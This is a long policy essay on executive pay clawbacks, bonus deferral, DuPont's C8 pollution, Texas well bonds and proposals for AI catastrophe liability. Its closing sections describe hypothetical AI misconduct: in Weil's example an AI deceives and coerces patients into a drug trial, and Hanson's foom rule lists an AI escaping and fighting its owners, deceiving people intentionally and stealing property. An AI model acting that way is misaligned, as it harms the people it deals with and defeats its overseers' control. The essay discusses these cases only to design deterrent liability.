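After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, to make listed companies recover executive pay that was based on incorrect financial statements. The SEC's final rule, Rule 10D-1, is set out in its *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*. Companies had until December 1, 2023 to adopt a recovery policy, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted*. A company that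 doesn't adopt and follow one can lose its listing, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

The rule applies when a company issues a restatement to correct a significant error in accounts it has already published. The company must recover any incentive pay its executives received above what they would have received on the correct figures. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) notes that this applies even if the executives were not at fault, and covers pay received in the three fiscal years before the company determined that it needed a restatement.

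Suppose a chief executive receives a $10 million bonus in 2027 for meeting a profit target. If the company discovers in 2029 that the bonus would have been only $6 million based on the correct figures, it has to recover $4 million. If it discovers the error in 2031, the rule no longer covers the bonus.

The rule covers current and former executive officers, including the president, the heads of finance and accounting, vice-presidents who run major divisions and anyone else who makes policy for the company (Biddle, Chan and Joo, 2020, *Clawback Adoptions, Managerial Compensation Incentives, Capital Investment Mix and Efficiency*). A research director who helps set company policy might count, but most researchers would not. The company also can't compensate executives for what they lose, according to the rule's text on the website of the accounting firm PwC.

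For an AI developer, the rule's main limitation is that it would not require anyone to return pay if a model caused a disaster but the company's accounts were correct. It also covers only pay that depends on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price, so it excludes shares that vest simply because an executive stays at the company.

### Deferral, malus and clawback for bankers

European banking rules target risk-taking more directly. In the EU, banks must hold back at least 40 percent of a senior risk-taker's bonus, or 60 percent of a very large one, usually for four or five years. Britain went further, requiring banks to defer bonuses for three to seven years and to be able to claw them back for seven to ten, according to *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022). The rules apply well below board level, and at Barclays they covered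 1,746 employees, according to the bank's 2020 disclosures as reported in the same paper.

Suppose a bank awards a trader a bonus in 2026, pays half immediately and defers the other half until 2030, with a clawback period of seven years. If the bank learns in 2028 that the trader hid large risks, it can cancel the unpaid half and demand the paid half back. If it learns in 2032, it has already paid the whole bonus and has to recover all of it from the trader.

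In October 2025, British regulators cut the minimum bonus deferral period for the most senior bankers to four years, partly to help the UK compete with other financial centers. A government that imposed long deferral periods on AI developers would probably face similar pressure, since researchers can also move abroad.

### Why a longer wait can backfire

Hoffmann and colleagues examine what happens when a regulator makes a bank pay bonuses later than the bank would like. In their model, shareholders can't see whether a manager works hard at controlling risk. Carelessness makes the bank more likely to fail, though the failure may take years. So the bank promises a bonus that it will pay only if it survives until a certain date.

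Deferring a bonus for longer allows more time for the effects of carelessness to appear, but it also makes the bonus worth less to an impatient manager. Suppose a manager loses the bonus if the bank fails before it is paid. The bank has a 2 percent chance of failing each year under a careful manager and a 10 percent chance under a careless one, and the manager discounts future pay at 15 percent a year. The reward for care is the difference between what the bonus is worth today to a careful manager and to a careless one. For a $1 million bonus, that difference is about $70,000 if payment is due in one year, $156,000 in five years, $116,000 in ten and $33,000 in twenty.

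That calculation keeps the bonus fixed, but shareholders can change it or pay a higher salary, which the manager keeps whatever happens. In the model, shareholders want less care than society does, because lenders expect the government to rescue a failing bank and so lend to it at low rates. A deferral rule raises the cost of every contract it affects. It makes the bank safer only if it adds less to the cost of encouraging care than to the cost of tolerating carelessness.

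The manager's outside option matters a great deal here. Suppose the manager could earn a package worth $5 million elsewhere, which the bank must match, and the bank discounts at only 5 percent. The bank can choose a weak incentive, under which carelessness would cost the manager about $1.1 million in expected pay, or a strong one, which raises that loss to about $1.7 million. The table shows what the cheapest contract of each kind would cost the bank today, in millions of dollars.

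| Minimum deferral of bonuses | Weak incentive | Strong incentive | Extra cost of the strong incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.57 | 7.88 | 1.31 |
| 5 years | 6.87 | 7.88 | 1.01 |
| 10 years | 7.92 | 9.49 | 1.57 |

Without a rule, the bank provides the weak incentive by paying the whole package after three years and the strong one by paying it after five. A five-year minimum makes the weak incentive more expensive but doesn't change the cost of the strong one. The extra cost of encouraging care therefore falls, and the bank is more likely to choose the strong incentive.

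A ten-year minimum has the opposite effect. The bank would pay part of the package as salary and defer only as much as it needed to motivate the manager. A strong incentive requires a larger deferred bonus than a weak one, so the long wait raises its cost more and gives the bank more reason to choose the weak incentive. Hoffmann and colleagues find that sufficiently long deferral always backfires in this way, whatever the manager's outside option.

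Even moderate deferral may not help if the manager has no good alternative to the job. The bank can then strengthen the incentive by making the bonus larger instead of later, and deferral makes larger bonuses more expensive. In this case, moderate deferral encourages care only if an extra year reveals more about a more careful manager.

In the model, adding a bonus clawback to a deferral rule makes no difference, because a bank that has to delay the bonus will already make it depend on the bank's survival. A clawback that also covers salary can prevent long deferral from backfiring, but only when the manager has good options elsewhere.

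Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that regulators should first make shareholders put more of their own money at risk, because that addresses why shareholders tolerate carelessness. They think moderate deferral could supplement this for employees with lucrative alternatives. Their assumption that banks redesign pay has some support outside the model. Colonnello and colleagues, whom they cite, found that banks changed salaries and bonuses in response to pay regulation.

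### AI researchers and their outside options

AI researchers are in the group for whom moderate deferral works best in the model, because rival developers compete fiercely to hire them. But that competition makes deferral expensive for an employer that tries it alone. With the same discount rates, a developer that deferred a researcher's entire $5 million package for five years would have to spend $7.9 million in today's money to match a rival that paid immediately. A rule covering every developer would stop rivals from offering the money sooner, although companies in other countries might still do so.

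The model also assumes that the employee's care affects whether the whole company survives. This might be true of a chief executive or the head of a safety team, but not of most researchers, who cannot stop a release. Deferring their pay would cost a lot and would mainly give them a reason to watch their managers. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise warn against applying the same rule to executives, traders and risk managers.

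In an AI race, a company's survival is also a poor measure of how careful it has been. A bank that controls its risks is more likely to survive, but an AI developer that spends months on testing may go out of business because a rival overtakes it. A bonus that depends only on the company's survival could therefore reward racing, so a deferral rule for AI would need a separate safety condition.

A deferral long enough to reveal harm may be too long for the incentive to work. In the model, a moderate deferral is only slightly longer than the one the company would choose for itself. If developers would choose four years and the harm takes ten to appear, regulators could not simply extend the British approach to ten years.

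### What happened when companies adopted clawbacks

Many American companies adopted clawbacks before Rule 10D-1 required them. Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018) report in *Not all clawbacks are the same* that about 45 percent of the non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, had a voluntary policy by 2013. They scored the wording of 4,464 of these policies from 2007 to 2013. A policy scored higher if it covered more kinds of pay, more employees, a longer period and more triggering events, and if it obliged the company to act.

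One study matched companies that had adopted strong clawback policies with similar companies that had adopted weak ones. After adoption, the companies with strong policies had fewer financial restatements and replaced their chief executives less often. Companies with weak policies showed no significant benefit over companies with no clawback. An AI developer could therefore announce a clawback that had little effect on behavior.

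The strong clawbacks may not account for all of these effects. A company that only adds a risk of losing pay should have to offer its chief executive more pay in return, but pay fell at the companies with strong policies. Erkens and colleagues think that these companies were also improving their supervision and internal controls, which would have made an accidental restatement less likely and the clawback less threatening. The findings support the reforms as a package, but it is impossible to tell how much the clawback contributed.

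Fewer restatements might not mean better accounts. Biddle and colleagues describe an objection by Denis, who argued that executives facing a clawback have more reason to resist restating accounts that are wrong. Similarly, if AI executives lost pay whenever their company reported a dangerous incident, they might try to keep incidents from being reported.

Clawbacks can also change how a company operates, not just how it reports its results. According to Biddle and colleagues, Chan and colleagues found that after companies adopted clawbacks, managers cut spending on research, advertising and general expenses to raise short-term profits. Manipulating the accounts had become riskier because it could lead to a restatement and trigger the clawback. Cutting a research budget also raises profit, but the clawback does not apply because the accounts remain accurate.

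Biddle and colleagues compared companies behind 136 voluntary clawback adoptions between 2005 and 2012 with similar companies that had no clawback. Where executives' pay depended heavily on performance, the adopting companies shifted money from research to capital spending. Research usually reduces profit in the year a company pays for it, whereas accountants spread the cost of a building over many years. The researchers found no such shift when they repeated the test with false adoption dates two or three years earlier, which makes it less likely that the companies were already moving in that direction.

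At an AI developer, the equivalent would be to hire fewer researchers and build more data centers. Safety research would be easy to cut because it brings in little revenue. This is only an extrapolation from other industries, and AI investors currently seem to tolerate large losses. But it is a reason to base a safety clawback on the company's conduct rather than its profits.

### Do clawbacks make companies less risky?

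The most direct evidence that clawbacks reduce risk comes from Babenko and colleagues. They found that companies with clawbacks spent less on both research and capital projects and had less volatile performance, and concluded that managers had stopped taking excessive risks. Biddle and colleagues disagree. They found that capital spending rose where pay depended heavily on performance, and that clawbacks had no significant effect on the volatility of performance. They add that Babenko and colleagues did not match companies that had clawbacks with similar companies that didn't.

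Both studies measure risk to the company's own results, but a developer could have steady profits while selling a model that was dangerous to the public.

In a laboratory experiment that Bank of England researchers published in 2018, participants who received a share of their investment returns took less risk when the researchers capped their bonuses or could take them back after losses. These restrictions had less effect when participants had to reach a high target or outperform others to earn a bonus. An AI executive whose pay depends on beating rivals may respond the same way, so a developer would have to change the criteria for earning a bonus as well as those for losing it.

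### How often companies take pay back

Clawbacks deter executives only to the extent that they expect them to be enforced. An earlier American law, from 2002, let the SEC recover pay from chief executives and finance chiefs if misconduct had led to a restatement. The law professor Jesse Fried counted just 14 enforcement actions over the next decade. According to Biddle and colleagues, Fried and Shilon argued that companies also rarely enforced their own clawback policies, even after a restatement.

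Boards may find it embarrassing and expensive to sue a colleague to recover pay. Rule 10D-1 reduces their discretion, because the company can lose its listing if they don't act. A voluntary safety clawback would carry no such penalty for inaction unless a regulator or a contract imposed one.

Canceling unpaid awards, known as malus, is easier than recovering money already paid, known as clawback. In 2016 John Stumpf, the chief executive of the American bank Wells Fargo, gave up $41 million in unvested shares after employees opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank did not have to collect anything from him. This gives an AI developer good reason to prefer malus to clawback wherever it can hold the money long enough.

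### Designing a clawback for AI safety failures

A financial restatement works well as a trigger for clawbacks because accountants and auditors have detailed rules for deciding whether a company needs one. AI safety has no equivalent rules, and "releasing an unsafe model" is too vague to serve as a trigger. If clawbacks applied only after a disaster, careful executives could lose pay through bad luck, while reckless executives who were lucky would keep theirs.

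A better trigger would be a specific breach that an outsider could verify, such as releasing a model without a required test or approval. Anthropic already has approval steps that could serve this purpose. According to Sharma (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve the risk report.

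Sharma recommends that boards specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and that the company record the reasons for an override before the release. These records would make a clawback much easier to enforce, since an investigator years later would know who made the decision and why. Sharma also calls for clear consequences for unauthorized overrides, and losing deferred pay could be one of them.

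If a board cancels pay only when executives skip required tests, they could complete every test and still ignore a danger that the tests did not cover. The board could also cancel pay after a serious incident, but only if an independent inquiry found that executives had ignored warnings. It could reduce the penalty for executives who reported the problem promptly, so that they had less reason to hide it.

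The amount at risk has to be large. Suppose an early release is worth $2 million to an executive personally, and there is a 30 percent chance that investigators will discover within five years that the company skipped a test. If the executive discounts future pay at 15 percent a year, about $13.4 million of deferred pay would have to be at stake to outweigh the gain. If the company had already paid the money and could expect to recover only half of it, the figure would be $26.8 million.

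Extending the period to ten years helps only if it makes discovery much more likely. Even if it doubled the chance of discovery to 60 percent, about $13.5 million would have to be at stake, almost the same as before. A breach of procedure can be discovered within months, so a period meant to catch breaches could be shorter than one meant to catch harm. Harm that takes a decade to appear might require a clawback period longer than the British one, and by then the executive may have spent the money or given it away.

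### What AI companies' pay depends on

Listed AI companies have to recover pay after a restatement, but anything beyond that is mostly up to their boards. Microsoft has taken steps to link pay to security. According to its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, it launched the Secure Future Initiative to improve its protection against cyberattacks. In 2024, after hackers had broken into its systems, it said part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. That year its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus, and the board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million.

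The cut was small next to Nadella's total pay of $79.1 million for the year, most of it in shares. Commercial results also still affect his total pay, which dipped to $90.6 million in 2026 because of weaker Xbox gaming revenue, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft's arrangement concerns cybersecurity, which is only part of AI safety, and a yearly bonus review can't respond to harm that appears much later.

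Anthropic's executives already have a lot of deferred pay. In 2026 the company gave Dario Amodei and its president, Daniela Amodei, large grants of stock units, which become shares in quarterly installments over several years. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Anthropic had to go public and that the Amodeis have to stay at the company. Neither condition depends on how carefully Anthropic tests its models. They are also not financial measures, so Rule 10D-1 would probably not apply to the units even after a restatement.

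SpaceX's awards to Elon Musk require him to stay and the company to reach certain market values, and one also requires a human colony on Mars. Gerut reports that the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. Although this payoff is delayed, it rewards growth, and xAI's success in the AI race would contribute to that growth.

A safety condition on new grants would barely affect Anthropic's founders. At a company valuation of $2 trillion, the options and stock units that each Amodei received in 2026 would be worth about $505 million, less than 2 percent of a founder's stake of roughly $30 billion. A clawback would threaten a substantial part of their wealth only if it covered shares they already own, and they would have to agree to that. The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give 80 percent of their stock to philanthropy. If they keep them, much of any loss from a clawback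 would fall on the charities they support.

Anthropic's board is in a better position than most to impose such a condition on future pay. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who elect most of its directors as financially disinterested, so they would not lose money if a safety delay reduced the share price. Outside shareholders have much less power to make sure the trust does its job. Sharma notes that they can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year, which at Anthropic's value would mean investing many billions of dollars.

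## Have companies been deterred by harm they pay for years later?

Unlike a clawback, which recovers pay from an executive, a lawsuit can take money from the company itself. Few lawsuits over harm from AI have concluded, so the best evidence on damages paid years later comes from industries such as chemicals and oil, where harm can take decades to appear.

### When a company cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people and companies behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion could cause an accident that does $100 billion of harm, and a safety program would cut the chance of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, the program prevents $1 billion of harm. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it owns, so the program saves it only $100 million on average. If the program costs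 $300 million, the company would refuse to run it even though the public would want it to. Doubling the damages to $200 billion wouldn't change the company's decision, because it could still lose only $10 billion.

Delay makes this worse. If a court took ten years to reach a verdict and the company discounted at 15 percent a year, the program would be worth only about $25 million to it. The company could also pay out its money to shareholders during those ten years.

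Some companies escape paying because nobody catches them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this from the inability to pay, which earlier writers had often lumped together with it. The two problems need different remedies. If a rich company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a court could in theory make up for that by multiplying the damages by ten, but this would not deter a company any more if it could not pay even the original sum.

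### What DuPont knew about C8

The American chemical company DuPont had plenty of money, so its case helps show how much delay and secrecy matter on their own. From 1951 to 2013 it used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make the nonstick coating Teflon. Its plant in West Virginia released C8 into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the company's decisions from internal documents that came out in lawsuits.

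By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 builds up in the body and doesn't break down in the environment. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled C8 and found that two had been born with eye and nostril defects. It moved its female workers out of the C8 unit but told neither the authorities nor the people living nearby.

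In 1984 DuPont quietly sent employees to collect tap water from the area, and the samples contained C8. That May, the heads of its business units met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but reduce the emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and DuPont more than doubled its production.

The documents do not clearly show that anyone consciously decided to harm people. A memo about the meeting recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard. But in 1991, when the company's scientists asked for money to study exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued."

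The public learned about C8 only in the early 2000s, after a farming family whose cattle had died sued DuPont. In 2012 an independent science panel linked C8 to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, 33 years after the meeting, DuPont settled about 3,500 claims for $670 million.

### Why polluting looked profitable

According to the 1984 memo, an incinerator to destroy the waste would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the total cost at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They cautiously estimate the health damage to 70,000 people living nearby at $369 million, so for society the incinerator was clearly worth building.

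DuPont's shareholders had to compare the cost of the incinerator with the penalties and settlements the company might pay later. Those penalties and settlements came to about $1.14 billion through 2017, not counting the farmers' settlement, which is secret. Shapira and Zingales convert this to its 1984 value by discounting it at 9.8 percent a year, the rate on three-month US government debt. But ten-year government debt paid 13.5 percent on the day of the meeting, and a long-term rate seems more suitable for payments so far in the future. The table shows the results at both rates, in millions of 1984 dollars, assuming that the incinerator's running costs rise with expected inflation of 4.2 percent.

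| | Discounted at 9.8% | Discounted at 13.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the incinerator | 19 | 12 |
| Later penalties and settlements | 97 | 43 |
| Chance of paying them at which the two costs are equal | 19% | 27% |

Polluting without the incinerator was more profitable if the executives thought the chance of having to pay was below 19 percent, or 27 percent at the higher discount rate. Even at the lower rate, discounting reduced the bill to less than a tenth of its face value. The $670 million settlement was worth about $31 million in 1984. If DuPont had made every payment ten years sooner, the total would have been worth about $250 million at the lower rate, and the incinerator would have been worth buying if the chance of having to pay was above about 8 percent.

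Shapira and Zingales estimate that the profits from using C8 were worth about $1.1 billion in 1984, more than ten times the later bill. A company that cared only about profit would therefore have kept using C8 even if it had been certain of being caught.

DuPont's staff expected a large bill if the company was caught, since they described C8 as its "number one legal issue." Nobody knows how likely they thought it was that the company would be caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that a 19 percent chance would have seemed too high to them, because companies so often kept risks to themselves. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, chemical companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

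They also point out that it took several unlikely events to make DuPont pay. Through a family connection, the farmers found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how they worked. DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails that the other side later obtained. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Finally, Bilott's team used settlement money to fund a health study of about 65,000 people, which produced the evidence for the later claims. If these four events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6 percent.

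That figure probably understates the risk DuPont faced, because it covers only one way of being caught. Another lawyer or a government scientist might have found the problem. But the incinerator was an even worse deal for shareholders than the table suggests, because DuPont had been releasing C8 since 1951 and would still have owed something for the earlier pollution.

The delay protected individual decision-makers even better than it protected the company. By 2003, when the media began to cover C8 seriously, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired. News coverage didn't connect the other ten with the scandal. Even a ten-year clawback like the one Britain has used for senior bankers would have expired in 1994.

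### Bigger penalties or better odds of being caught

Research on crime has generally found that people respond more reliably to a higher chance of being caught than to a harsher punishment. In theory, a company that weighs average costs should respond equally to a doubling of either. Impatience may partly explain the difference, since doubling a ten-year prison sentence adds only years that begin a decade later. Most of this research concerns crimes by individuals, and a fine doesn't stretch into the future as a prison sentence does, so the finding may not fully apply to companies.

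Shapira and Zingales give two other reasons to doubt that larger penalties would have stopped DuPont. Larger penalties give a company more reason to hide evidence, and juries tend to base punitive damages on a company's wealth rather than its chance of escaping liability.

They would rather pay employees to report pollution, as the US government already does for some kinds of fraud. They also want courts to add interest to damages more readily for the years victims waited. Interest at the company's own discount rate would cancel the effect of delay. At 9.8 percent a year from 1984, it would have turned the $670 million settlement into about $14.7 billion. Many companies could not pay that much, so interest works best against rich ones.

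### Moving the danger to another company

A rich company can make itself harder to sue by putting its dangerous work in a separate company with few assets. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites Ringleb and Wiggins's 1990 argument that the risk of very large claims gives companies a reason to split off hazardous stages of production. DuPont moved the unit that dealt with C8 into a new company, Chemours, shortly before losing the first trial over people's illnesses. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were DuPont's main reason for the move, and the judge warned that it would not necessarily protect DuPont.

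Something similar happens with American oil and gas wells. Owners have to plug a well at the end of its life to stop leaks. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that wells with little revenue are especially likely to change hands and to end up with smaller companies. After a sale, wells produce about as much as others, but their owners are less likely to plug them. Avoiding the cleanup bill may not be the only motive for these sales, because the buyers may also be better at running old wells cheaply.

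Akey and Appel tested what happens when the law makes it easier for a parent company to avoid such bills. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the EPA can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even after a site has closed. Cleanups cost $43 million on average, and large ones can take decades. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some regions had made its parent pay if the parent had the power to control it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents in those regions more protection. Courts elsewhere had already been applying a narrow rule.

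The researchers compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants that belong to the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production methods. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution came from taking less care rather than producing more.

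This is better evidence than a single case like DuPont's, and it is more encouraging. Losing the threat of cleanup bills many years away changed companies' behavior, so they must have given those bills some weight. Investors reacted too, and shares in the most exposed parent companies rose by about 1 percent around the court hearing, long before most of the cleanups would have taken place. But the effect on pollution was modest and concentrated among subsidiaries in weak financial health, which were the most likely to leave their parents with a bill.

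Lenders can give companies a reason to prevent harm they would otherwise pay for only years later, by making precautions a condition of a loan. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, found that companies broke environmental rules about 18 percent more often after a US law reduced what their lenders might have to pay for cleanups. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that some companies polluted less, and borrowing became more expensive for them, after a 2008 court decision left their creditors with more of the cost.

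### Making Texas drillers pay in advance

Texas brought the cost forward more directly. When an oil company goes bankrupt before plugging its wells, the state is left with these "orphan wells." In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to guarantee some of the plugging costs in advance. A producer could deposit cash or buy a bond, which is an outside firm's promise to pay the state if the producer doesn't.

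In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied the rule's effects. The rule took effect for each company when the company renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and companies couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

Many small producers left the industry. According to Boomhower's online appendix, about 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7 percent left in both years. Companies outside the largest fifth cut their output by about 5 percent on average once they needed a bond. Small companies also handed over far more of their drilling leases than usual, and most of the production moved to larger companies with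 better environmental records.

Companies exiting the industry left behind about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by about 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on output because it mostly compares the years before and after the rule, when other things may have changed. Using neighboring Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower still estimated a 51 percent drop in blowouts.

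Bonds work because they turn a late, avoidable cost into one that the company pays now. Without a bond, a small driller can keep the money from its oil, go bankrupt and leave the state to plug the wells. The firm that sells a bond has to pay part of that bill, so it has reason to check the driller first. Insurers base premiums on whether a driller could cover its environmental costs and how safely it has operated, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). A driller with a bad record therefore pays more this year or cannot get a license. This affects even a very impatient driller, and the state doesn't have to win a lawsuit first.

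The bonds were small for such large effects. A company with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. Plugging a well has cost Texas about $23,000 on average in recent years, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, so the bond would cover only about a tenth of the cost of plugging ten. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from excluding companies that no bond seller trusted, rather than from making the remaining companies more careful.

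Some of the excluded companies may have been safe but short of money. Supporters of a 2003 bill to change the rule complained that many small producers couldn't find bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can keep out companies that should be allowed to operate. Shavell also finds that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can see how much care they take, but less careful if it can't. Boomhower is more positive about the Texas rule, because some of the production that stopped may have done society more harm than good.

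A bond also has to keep up with the cost it covers. McFarland noted that Texas had last revised its bond amounts in 1991. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026. The wells were deeper and more numerous, and the work had become more expensive.

### How far AI resembles these industries

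Frontier AI has the same problem of hidden knowledge. A developer sees its test results before anyone outside does, and a court might later treat them as proof that it knew about a danger. That gives the developer a reason to avoid testing, as DuPont did when it put off its study. If the harm appeared slowly, AI developers would also benefit from a long delay before any penalty.

But careful AI developers may give up much more than DuPont would have by paying for the incinerator, which would have cost less than 2 percent of the profits from C8 and would not have helped a rival overtake it. A developer that spends three months on extra testing could lose its lead. In that respect, testing is more like giving up C8, which would not have made financial sense for DuPont even if it had been certain to pay the later bill.

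The largest AI developers are also far richer than a Texas driller. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, so it could in principle pay for the $100 billion accident in Shavell's problem. However, most of that value depends on investors' expectations of future earnings and could collapse after an accident. A small developer could be judgment-proof even before an accident.

AI products change much faster than chemicals. DuPont used C8 for six decades, which gave scientists time to collect evidence from tens of thousands of people exposed to the same substance. An AI developer may replace a model within a year. If the harm were a cyberattack, victims might notice it within days and sue much sooner than DuPont's neighbors did. But if the harm built up slowly, they might struggle to prove which of several retired models had caused it.

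A bond would also be harder to price for an AI model than for an oil well. Every well eventually needs plugging, and the state knows roughly what that costs. Thousands of companies drill in Texas, so insurers can learn from past accidents which ones are careless. They could not learn this way from a single AI catastrophe that struck everyone at once.

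## Can liability for AI catastrophes deter developers in time?

DuPont settled with its neighbors 33 years after it decided to keep using the chemical C8. After an AI catastrophe, there might be no company left to pay damages and no court to order them. Several lawyers and economists want to make developers pay earlier, either through heavy damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse or through mandatory insurance.

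### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to make a developer expect to pay for all the harm it risks, including harm so large that nobody could ever collect compensation for it. Courts add punitive damages to the compensation for a victim's own losses, normally to punish outrageous behavior.

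Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, using the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but a system willing to do this might have done something far worse. Weil supposes that training and deploying it created a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. The company should then pay one-millionth of the value of human extinction, divided among the patients. Each patient's share is

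S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect compensation for. CP is the patient's ordinary compensation, and CT is the expected total of such compensation for everyone the system harms. EP measures how closely the patient's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the patient's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all injuries.

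Suppose a life is worth $10 million, a little less than American regulators usually assume. A 1 in 1 million risk to eight billion people is then an expected loss of $80 billion. Suppose also that ten patients each suffered $1 million of harm. Five joined because the AI deceived them, and their injuries have an EP of 1. The other five were harmed by ordinary dosing mistakes, with an EP of 0.2. The average EP is 0.6, so each deceived patient would receive about $13.3 billion in punitive damages and each of the others about $2.7 billion.

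Better dosing checks would reduce the ordinary compensation the company owes but not the $80 billion, unless they somehow prevented every claim. Making the system less willing to deceive people would reduce both amounts.

### Can a jury estimate a one-in-a-million risk?

The two sides in a trial would disagree enormously about the risk of extinction. If one expert put it at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages could be anywhere from $8 billion to $800 billion.

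Weil suggests that evaluators could examine each route to catastrophe separately, estimating the chance that the system is capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum for N, since evaluators may have missed some routes. The jury would then choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached when the company trained or deployed the system, ignoring anything learned from the accident. This would narrow the disagreement over N, but nobody can check such estimates against a record of past catastrophes.

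The formula also works less well for larger risks. At a 1 in 50,000 chance of extinction, the damages would be $1.6 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth when it went public. Any developer would be judgment-proof, so making its model even more dangerous would cost it nothing extra.

The damages also depend on how the jury measures CT. Suppose there was only a 10 percent chance that the system would injure anyone before a catastrophe. For the company's expected payment to be $80 billion, the court would have to award $800 billion when injuries did occur. The formula produces that award if CT is the harm the company should have expected beforehand. But Weil suggests that juries could estimate the harm the system actually did. Total damages would then be $80 billion, and the company's expected payment would be only $8 billion.

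Large damages could also encourage companies to eliminate small accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much to reduce the catastrophic risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says it is why the formula has to give so much weight to EP. A company that prevented every small accident would still avoid these damages, however dangerous its model was.

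American courts would also have to depart from precedent. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The deceived patients would get punitive damages of more than 13,000 times their compensation. In a 1993 case, the court considered harm that could have happened but didn't, and upheld an award 526 times the compensation. That is far below the ratio Weil's proposal would need. A legislature might avoid part of the problem by setting the charge itself, as it does with fines.

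### Larger damages for nearer misses

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a rule that would not require a jury to estimate the chance of extinction. The rule concerns "foom," a scenario in which an AI improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, because so many things have to go wrong for one to happen. Companies that worked hard to avoid the near misses would also make the disaster less likely.

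Hanson would make developers strictly liable, meaning that they would have to pay for the harm even if they had been careful. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers this way, because courts find it hard to judge how much care is enough. Developers would also have to carry insurance, and the damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose M, a sum above zero, and F, a multiplier above 1, in advance. N, which is different from Weil's N, is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property, or its owners monitored it negligently.

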